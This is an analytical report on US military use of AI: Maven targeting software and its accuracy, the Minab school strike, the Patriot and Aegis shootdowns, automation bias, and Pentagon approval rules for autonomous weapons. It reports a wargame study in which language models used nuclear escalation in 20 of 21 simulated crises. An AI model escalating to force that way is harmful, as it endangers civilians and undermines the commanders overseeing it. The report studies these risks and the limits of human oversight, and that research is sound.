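The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. Special operations troops in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. They later found some use for it, and in one raid the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

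The data company Palantir built the Maven Smart System to display such detections alongside other intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision programs draw a yellow box around each possible target in satellite or drone pictures. A user can select one and compare the time, distance and fuel involved in striking it with different aircraft and weapons. The user can then order the strike and watch the result. Language models answer questions about documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and propose courses of action.

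The system therefore has some role in most of the steps in the table, but its role varies. Its vision programs detect and classify objects themselves, while its information about a building's status can depend on records that people compiled years earlier. Every US combatant command was using the system by September 2026, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

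### How accurate are the machines and the analysts?

Most of the public accuracy figures are several years old. Kraus gives one for Somalia, and *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) collects the others shown in the table.

| Date | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 2018 | Maven's early detections in Somalia | Wrong more than half the time |
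| 2021 | Experimental Air Force targeting software in real conditions | About 25% right, while reporting 90% confidence |
| Published 2024 | Maven identifying objects, overall | About 60% right |
| Published 2024 | Maven in bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% right |
| Published 2024 | Human analysts | 84% right |

Accuracy also depends on the terrain and on what the enemy does. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, says that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, and that its accuracy can drop in deserts where the weather abruptly changes the landscape. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. An operator who has seen automatic classification work in one country therefore can't assume it will work in another.

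The Air Force's 2021 experiment produced the most worrying result in the table. An operator who set this program to return every case below 80% confidence would probably have received few cases and accepted many wrong answers. The general in charge said the program had been trained on the wrong data, a problem developers can fix only after they discover it.

"60% right" also needs a definition. Suppose an area contains 50 missile launchers and 5,000 lorries, and software labels 60% of each correctly. It finds 30 launchers but also labels 2,000 lorries as launchers, so only about 1.5% of the objects it labels as launchers really are launchers. At the analysts' 84%, the share would still be only about 5%. That many false alarms would overwhelm users, so the Pentagon's percentage probably measures something else, such as the share of chosen test objects that the software named correctly. A buyer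 would need separate figures for misses and false alarms for each type of object.

Image models have improved greatly since 2024, so the old figures probably understate what Maven can do now. Those figures don't show how much better it has become at identifying targets under camouflage or in snow.

### The case for delegating the search

The comparison of 60% with 84% applies only when an analyst looks at the image, and often nobody does. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. If 100 launchers are spread evenly across a set of images and analysts have time to review a tenth of it, they will find about eight. Software that finds 60% of launchers can search the whole set and find 60, provided that people can discard its false detections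 quickly.

Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) likewise says that algorithms can identify objects on a larger scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. Fatigue strengthens the argument for machines, because software does not tire over a night of screening images. The failure to spot the person in the bushes in Somalia is a single case, but it is the kind of mistake one would expect from tired screeners.

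There is also evidence that software reduces the number of staff needed. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Even if the exercises were much easier than the war, some of this hundredfold difference is probably a real saving. But the comparison covers only how much work each group could do and doesn't count wrong targets.

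Operators already have good reason to delegate the first search of an image to a computer, as long as they don't treat a search that finds nothing as proof that the area is empty.

Warning friendly crews is another promising use. On 12 May 2026, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators about a tool that his staff had built on the first day of the war with Iran. Intelligence about threats to aircraft often sits on top-secret networks that crews can't see. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that the tool picks out the relevant data, converts it to a lower classification and sends it to cockpits and drone control stations. Conley said this takes two or three seconds, compared with 20 to 30 minutes by hand. Nine people supervise the software without handling each message.

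A Reaper flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres in three seconds and 100 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a warning prepared by hand could arrive after the drone had flown past the missile battery.

Conley also said that the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days, but this is an official's claim, and he gave no number. To support a number, analysts would have to estimate how many of the warned aircraft an enemy would otherwise have hit. Even without that estimate, the function is a good candidate for delegation. A false warning usually leads only to a detour, and a missed threat leaves the crew no worse off than they would be without the tool, unless they have come to assume that no warning means no threat. A less obvious risk is that the software could pass on information that should have stayed secret.

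### The strike on the school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could have managed before. The total doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because teams work in parallel and can prepare targets before a war.

One of the sites hit that day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Just Security, the school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which are a lawful target. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite pictures, which found that the school had been inside the naval compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

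A UN fact-finding mission found that an American strike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

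**Official statements.** Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, described the command's general practice in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now!, saying that AI tools help sift data and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Investigators in the Pentagon's own inquiry submitted their findings in April. An official told KEYT that the military then needed to look further because the failures went back years. The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry in late October, and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) covered reports that senior officials meant to hold it until after the November elections.

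**Anonymous accounts.** What the public knows about the inquiry comes mainly from unnamed officials speaking to reporters:

- In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected ordinary human error. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a similar account of an error in the intelligence.
- CNN's sources said that staff had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that these alerts were part of the Pentagon's software for developing targets.
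- In September, American press reports described an analyst who had noticed the site's new use in 2019 and recorded it in a system with no connection to the main database. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of those reports, says that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent records.
- In October, Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, that Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking, and that some staff trusted those recommendations too much.

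The March and October accounts are compatible, because software can work as its makers intended and still recommend striking a school if its data lists the building as a barracks. Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether the site was on a target list before Maven ranked it, whether any program examined a recent picture of it, or what the person who approved the strike saw. The role of Claude, the Anthropic language model in Maven, is also unclear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest.

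If the September account is right, staff relied on Maven to notice stale records without having decided to delegate that function. Palantir's spokesman says the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. A person may have approved the target without checking the most important fact about it.

Such a gap is much more dangerous at scale. A database with one wrong entry in 1,000 would be excellent for most purposes, but at 1,000 targets a day it would produce an average of one wrong target a day. Spending half an hour checking each site's current use would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A military that once put 2,000 people in a targeting cell could staff that. Livingstone reports that the Pentagon had instead cut Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said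 that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the school.

Software might have helped here, because commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. A program could compare each record with recent imagery and send mismatches to an analyst. Many false alarms would be acceptable, since each would take only some of the analyst's time. Checking for reasons not to strike is therefore easier to delegate than choosing what to strike, as long as the analyst still checks the sites the program doesn't flag.

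### The September hearing and the call for a ban

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has shaped. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing offered arguments about such systems rather than new facts about Minab.

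A military officer's account supports the witnesses' concern. He told Manson how he agreed with Maven's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He wasn't necessarily wrong to accept them, since the detections may have been obvious, but an approval that takes a second leaves no time to look at the site's history.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. A moratorium would reduce the rate of strikes and give people more time to consider each one. But it would not have corrected the record for Minab, and people have a history of choosing targets badly themselves. In August 2021, an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul after the military, without any help from Maven, mistook an aid worker's car for a bomb. A member of the Maven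 team later claimed that AI on the drone's camera feed would have saved the civilians. That is doubtful, because the military's mistake was about what the driver intended, not about identifying the car. No published figure suggests that Maven can judge intent any better.

### When experts disagree about the answer

A recommendation to use force may have no correct answer to test it against, whereas testers judging a claim about a building can at least assume there is a fact they don't know. Two experienced commanders with the same facts can disagree about whether to respond to an attack on a ship, and no later event will prove either right, because nobody sees what the other choice would have led to.

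Researchers have used wargames to study language models in this position. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* describes work at King's College London in which frontier models played 21 simulated nuclear crises. In 20 of them (95%), the models used nuclear escalation as one more strategic option, not as something to reserve for when all else had failed. That is a reason not to let such a model choose. It is weaker evidence that models are more reckless than people, because that comparison would require people to play the same crises. Both people and models may also escalate more readily when they know the crisis is simulated.

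An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), had 214 national security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and compared them with language models simulating the same teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but they could be more aggressive and changed significantly with details of the scenario. The models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so the size of the difference is out of date. The method is still useful because it shows where a model's choices differ from those of the people it would advise. A commander would want to know that before a crisis, even if the model's choices are sometimes better.

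DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, deals with battlefield triage, the choice of whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics can handle. One trusted medic may favour the patient with the best chance of survival, and another the patient in the most danger. Because of such disagreements, the researchers measure the attributes that lead experts to decide differently and try to build software that matches a particular person's attributes, rather than scoring it against a single right answer. In the planned evaluation, medical professionals see decisions by people and by algorithms without knowing which are which, and say whom they would delegate to.

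Early work shows that the matching is possible in principle. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and how far a patient's past conduct should count. They shifted open language models towards different attributes by giving them written instructions, without retraining. But a few dozen written scenarios are weak evidence about a medic's choices under fire. A professional's willingness to delegate also measures only their trust in the software, which might save fewer lives than the software they rejected.

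The same method could give a commander software that weighs risks as a cautious officer would, but it would help only with the part of the decision that depends on values. US policy on autonomous weapons requires that people be able to exercise judgement over the use of force, and the law protects a school whatever the commander prefers. Software that weighed risks like the most careful officer in Central Command would still have recommended striking the school in Minab if its records listed the building as a barracks and nothing prompted it to check.

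## Does a human supervisor make up for a machine's errors?

Human approval makes an immature function safer only if the person can recognise a wrong output in the time available and is willing to overrule it. Militaries often say that software that might make a serious mistake is safe because a person approves its output, as Central Command said about Maven. Crews of automated air-defence systems have worked under this arrangement for decades, and investigators have examined some of their worst mistakes in detail.

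### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army used its Patriot batteries mainly to shoot down ballistic missiles. The batteries could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from a mission began descending towards a base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains what happened next.

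The Tornado's descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world. The crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. They sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules allowed, killing both men aboard. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

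The crew checked for a friendly reply before firing, but this gave them almost no new information because the computer had already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without any warning to the aircraft's crew.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and fired on it, but nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley, an Army psychologist who led research on the crews' performance, describes the sequence in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

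1. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before any launch. The batteries stayed in automatic mode.
2. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.
3. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare.
4. In automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired.
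5. The missile searched for its target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

Commanders had added a human safeguard after the first accident. It failed because the officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

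### What the inquiries found

The British inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board (2005) identified three wider problems. The identification equipment performed very poorly, as exercises had already shown. Batteries received little information from other radars. They also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but they faced only nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights.

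Those figures show how easily a crew can trust such a system too much. Patriot engaged only 11 targets, the nine missiles and the two aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were against friendly aircraft. (Some accounts include the F-16 incident and give three out of 12.) A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know that percentage, but Patriot can seem very reliable because it shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights.

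The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That would have helped with the F/A-18, where the system fired without a clear human decision. It would have helped less with the Tornado, because the operators already decided whether to fire and lacked the information to decide well.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the Patriot accidents as cases of automation bias. This bias can cause errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine did not alert them, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong output. The shootdowns fit the second kind. But "bias" may be too harsh a word for the crew that shot down the Tornado, who had almost no evidence that the symbol on their screen was wrong.

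### How the Navy uses Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships and, like the Army's Patriot, can identify aircraft and fire at them by itself. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services used these systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify each track, and a 1991 training manual warned them that an aircraft's identification equipment might be broken.

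Even so, a Navy crew with one minute to decide might also have shot down the Tornado. Under the manual, sailors were supposed to send friendly aircraft to look at an unidentified contact, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short.

People can also misread correct information from a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats, reported that it was descending towards them as an attacking aircraft would.

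In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) blames the design of the Aegis system more than the crew for the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings taken at different times. During development, an engineer with combat experience had argued for including such an indicator but was overruled. Aegis may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft that was landing. If so, a sailor who looked up the old number would have seen a descent.

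These accidents don't show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer, because there are too few of them, the two systems work in different surroundings, and Kahn and colleagues don't report how many errors each service's crews caught. The accidents do show that an operator's approval depends on what the display shows. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) likewise argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

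### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who supervise a process notice and correct faults more slowly than people who carry it out themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. After the Patriot accidents, Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the machine worked, but it also left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the machine failed. These harms were most likely when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information.

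Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose that more automation cuts the error rate in routine cases from 5% to 2%, but raises the operator's error rate during a machine failure from 20% to 60%. If the machine fails in 1% of cases, the total error rate falls from about 5.2% to 2.6%. If it fails in 10% of cases, the total rises from 6.5% to 7.8%. In this example, more automation reduces total errors only if the machine fails in fewer than about 7% of cases. A supervisor is therefore a poor remedy for an immature function, because such a function fails often and a supervisor who is out of the loop handles failures badly.

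Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in complex work, where people and machines interact in ways nobody designed. Their objection is a good reason not to rely on the exact size of the effect, but the direction of the effect matches what Hawley saw in Patriot crews.

Supervisors are also likely to find other things to do. Highly automated cars give drivers that opportunity, and a review of driving studies, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that drivers of automated cars who did something else became less aware of the situation than manual drivers. According to Kahn and colleagues, even Tesla's president drove past his exits while testing the company's Autopilot in 2016 because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

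Taking back control can cause an accident too. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* switched its navigation system to a backup mode. Ding explains that this mode let crew at different stations take over the steering, and the sailors became confused about which station controlled which propeller. About an hour later the ship turned sharply into a tanker, and ten sailors died.

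### Why a drone supervisor is not an air traffic controller

In 2012 the Defense Science Board called it a fallacy to argue that one person can supervise many drones because one air traffic controller safely handles many aircraft. When an airliner has an engine fire, the controller clears the way and the pilot deals with the fire. A drone has no pilot on board, so its supervisor has to switch from watching dots on a screen to flying a damaged aircraft, perhaps without knowing what is wrong with it.

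The board noted that programmes had demonstrated one operator controlling four aircraft when everything went to plan, but had not explored what happened after a serious failure. Suppose one operator supervises three Reapers, and each independently needs the operator's full attention 5% of the time. Two or more will need it at the same time for about four minutes of a ten-hour flight. But if an enemy jams satellite navigation in the area, all three may need it together. The number of drones one person can supervise therefore depends on how often the drones fail at the same time and how long each can stay safe without help.

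### Do people and AI decide better together?

Even a fully attentive supervisor may not improve on the machine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

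Pairing people with an AI helped when the people were better at the task than the AI. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Someone who is good at a task can probably also tell when to follow the machine, while someone worse at it will often overrule correct answers. Pairs also did relatively better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

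The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. Models have since improved so much that AI now outperforms people on many more tasks, and requiring a person's approval on those tasks may lower accuracy. A military could still want the approval if people catch the most harmful errors, but average accuracy does not show whether they do.

Newer models' failures are also hard to predict, which makes supervision difficult. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) reviewed METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A supervisor who spent most of their time checking the hardest-looking work would have missed those failures.

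People's knowledge of AI also affects how they use it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make operators worse supervisors than no course, though the experiment did not test courses.

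These were members of the public with nothing at stake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the public with people at the US Military Academy at West Point, and describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to the bias. The paper suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the risk, but the military group also differs from the public in other ways, such as having been selected by the academy.

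The Patriot crews were soldiers too, and they had been trained to trust the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* accepts that decisions high up in a military can cause over-reliance even if individual operators are not biased. An experiment on individuals would not detect that kind of over-reliance.

Estimates of how often people accept wrong advice vary with the task. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted it 60% to 80% of the time in high-stakes work. If that applied to the supply-route planner, the officer would catch 20% to 40% of bad routes. The officer needed to catch more than 35% for checking to be better than planning by hand, so an approval step might or might not be worth having. A military would have to measure how often its own staff accept wrong advice, for example by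 planting known errors in the plans they review.

### Which remedies work?

Hawley recommends training crews on "tough cases" that stretch their understanding of the system. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its training and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Training on past failures seems to prepare crews better for those failures than for new ones.

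**Showing uncertainty.** A display could show the crew that a track only loosely fits the criteria for a missile. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its answers significantly changed how well human-AI pairs performed. One likely reason is that, on some tasks, a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. A confidence score also helps only if it changes what the operator does, which is difficult in one minute.

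**Supervisors can commit to an answer before they see the machine's.** This prevents them from simply copying it. Suppose that an officer is wrong about 20% of tracks and the software about 10%, and that their errors are independent. If the only possible answers are friend and enemy, the officer will disagree with 80% of the software's mistakes. But the two will disagree on 26% of all tracks, and the officer will be wrong in about two-thirds of those cases. Somebody still has to settle each disagreement, and the software has saved no work because the officer has judged every track by hand. This remedy suits occasional, important decisions, and a staff can also use it on a random sample of routine ones. The case for it here rests on reasoning alone, because neither the Patriot inquiries nor the experiments above tested it.

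Two officers who each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84% if their misses are independent. If both look at the same wrong symbol, the second may add nothing. The British inquiry thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had seen the wider air picture. The battery lacked that picture because its communications equipment was still in transit. This is one inquiry's judgement about one accident, but it suggests that a second source of information helps more than a second person's approval.

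A human supervisor needs enough time to carry out the check. The Tornado inquiry's finding about waiting is good evidence that a short delay can prevent a mistake, but waiting is dangerous if the missile is real. A planning staff with several hours can check a plan properly, so a person's approval is a much stronger safeguard in planning than in air defence. If an officer needs half an hour to verify a building's current use, a rule that allows five minutes does not help much.

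*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets for pilots. Pilots who kept control of releasing the weapon responded faster on a separate monitoring task than those whose system did everything. This agrees with the finding by Onnasch and colleagues that automating the choice of action does the most harm. But the Patriot crew also kept control of the weapon, so an active role cannot make up for poor information.

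### When operators trust the machine too little

A military can also overcorrect. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. Patriot had engaged all nine earlier ones, with eight confirmed successes and one probable, so the order could have led to many deaths.

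Hawley accepts that a large missile attack requires a high level of automation, because operators who insist on approving each shot would be overwhelmed. The Air Force's discussion of AI agents now includes the same argument. Experts quoted in Barrett's *‘It’s not science fiction’* (2026) warn that the military must prepare for fast and reckless enemy agents that may operate with less oversight. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, argued more bluntly for machines over human operators, according to Stassis's *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026).

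An enemy's speed is a reason to delegate a function only if the computer performs it reliably. An agent that quickly attacks friendly aircraft helps the enemy. When there is no time for approval, the useful human decisions are the ones made earlier, such as where the system may fire and which flight paths count as hostile. In the Tornado's case, the British inquiry wanted criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, which would not have slowed the missile crew down.

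The Air Force also wants its people to trust agents more. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that this will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Stassis (2026) reports in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* that Kendall expects simulations and exercises to be the key to operators' trust in uncrewed wingmen. Exercises are a sensible place to learn what a wingman can do, but they should not aim to raise trust in an unreliable one. An exercise in which the software always succeeds would repeat the Army's mistake with Patriot. Pilots should finish some exercises trusting the wingman less, at least for the tasks it failed.

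### Losing the skill to take over

Supervisors need to be able to do the job they supervise, but delegating it takes away their practice. Hawley writes that operators may lose basic proficiency, and that pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls already have this problem. Kahn and colleagues add that automation has made air travel safer while giving pilots fewer chances to handle difficult situations by hand. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear the same for commanders, whose judgement develops through practice.

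None of these works measures how fast the skill declines, which probably varies with the task. The Army made the problem worse after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War by giving operators less training and using less experienced crews, apparently believing that an automated system needed less expertise. Hawley argues that such systems often need more, because people are left to handle the unusual cases.

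Simulators can provide some practice, but it is hard to simulate the extreme situations in which a person would have to step in. For planning, a simpler solution is to do some of the work by hand. In the supply-route example, if a bad route wastes 1,000 minutes, planning by hand takes an average of 70 minutes per route, including time wasted on bad routes, and checking the software's route takes 45. Planning one route in ten by hand would raise the average to 47.5 minutes. The officer would stay in practice, and comparing those routes with the software's would help show whether the software was getting worse.

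## Who decides that a military function may be delegated, and on what evidence?

The officer in the supply-route example may be able to start using planning software without asking anyone. For most weapons that pick their own targets, the US military requires three senior officials to approve the weapon before development and three to approve it before use. Fault diagnosis, planning and target recommendations have looser rules, and it is often unclear who has decided that the software is good enough.

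### From developer to battlefield

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The first version came out in November 2012, four months after the Defense Science Board's report. The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own once activated.

Suppose a company proposes an armed drone that can search a fixed area for missile launchers and attack any it finds, even after losing its data link. The table shows who would have to agree, and on what evidence.

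| Step | Who decides | What they must check |
|---|---|---|
| Starting formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows human judgement and limits attacks in time and area; realistic tests are planned; lawyers have done a first review |
| Testing | The military service; the operational test office approves test plans for programmes it oversees | The drone works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts |
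| Fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Test results, operator training and a full legal review; someone will monitor the drone and can reprogram it quickly |
| Use in a war | The combatant commander, who runs operations in a region | The use matches the design, the testing and the approval |
| Updating the software | The service, with the test offices; the senior officials again if the change is substantial | Safety features still work |

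Any of the three officials can block the drone by refusing to approve it. The operational test office can reject a test plan but has no vote on fielding. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off, but they can't use them once they lose the link to the drone. So the drone must break off an attack by itself if it can't finish it within its limits.

If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. The waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules, which are in a separate section.

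### What the reviewers require

The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. For the drone that hunts launchers, a commander could exercise judgement beforehand by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target. The directive's more detailed requirements have more practical effect. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and see what the system is doing, and the services must certify that training has covered the system's limitations.

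The testing rules address several of the Defense Science Board's complaints from 2012. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and test again after software changes. But the standard of proof is only "sufficient confidence" that the service has minimised the probability and consequences of failure. According to the glossary, "minimised" here means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels, not to the lowest possible level.

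The directive gives no number for "acceptable", though it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". A single threshold for all weapons would make little sense, since attacking a school bus is worse than missing a launcher. Reviewers could still require each applicant to name a figure. If a service had to promise no more than one unintended attack in 1,000 uses, it would be clear that 50 trials without one were not enough, because they can't rule out a rate of 6%.

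### Weapons that skip the senior review

Some autonomous weapons need no senior review. The largest exemption covers systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they aim at objects and an operator supervises them. Patriot and Aegis fit that description, so the exempt category includes the kind of weapon behind the shootdowns of 2003. Speed is a good reason not to require approval for each shot, but it is a poor reason to skip a review that takes place years earlier. (Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's testing rules.)

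Many weapons that shoot down drones would also qualify. The Pentagon is now trying to shorten its other approval processes for buying and fielding these weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend on how people use it. A missile that finds its target after launch qualifies if crews fire it so that only the chosen target is likely to be in its seeker's view. If they fire the same missile into a crowded area, the missile itself could be selecting the target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

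### Software that is not a weapon

The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities or anything else that isn't a weapon system. A maintenance program or a tool for generating courses of action therefore needs no approval under it.

It is less clear how the directive applies to targeting software. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon system to identify, cue and prioritise targets as long as an operator selects them, which describes much of what Maven does. If officials count Maven as part of a weapon system, the testing rules apply but the senior review is not required. Otherwise, neither requirement applies. Testing the missiles alone would not have prevented the strike on the school at Minab, because the error was in the record of what the building was.

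CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still apply the term "autonomous weapon" to drones and missiles, and should extend it to software that selects targets and directs force. Its proposed definition covers software that can act without further human intervention, which would exclude Maven as long as a person chooses each target. Elsewhere, CSIS proposes covering any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would probably include Maven.

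Other rules cover AI outside weapons, but they are more general. Ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 require every AI system to have well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. A 2022 plan divided the work of applying the principles into 64 tasks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audited that work in October 2026. By then the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), which summarises the audit, reports that 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished in April. The Pentagon had also counted completed tasks but had not measured whether they made any system more trustworthy.

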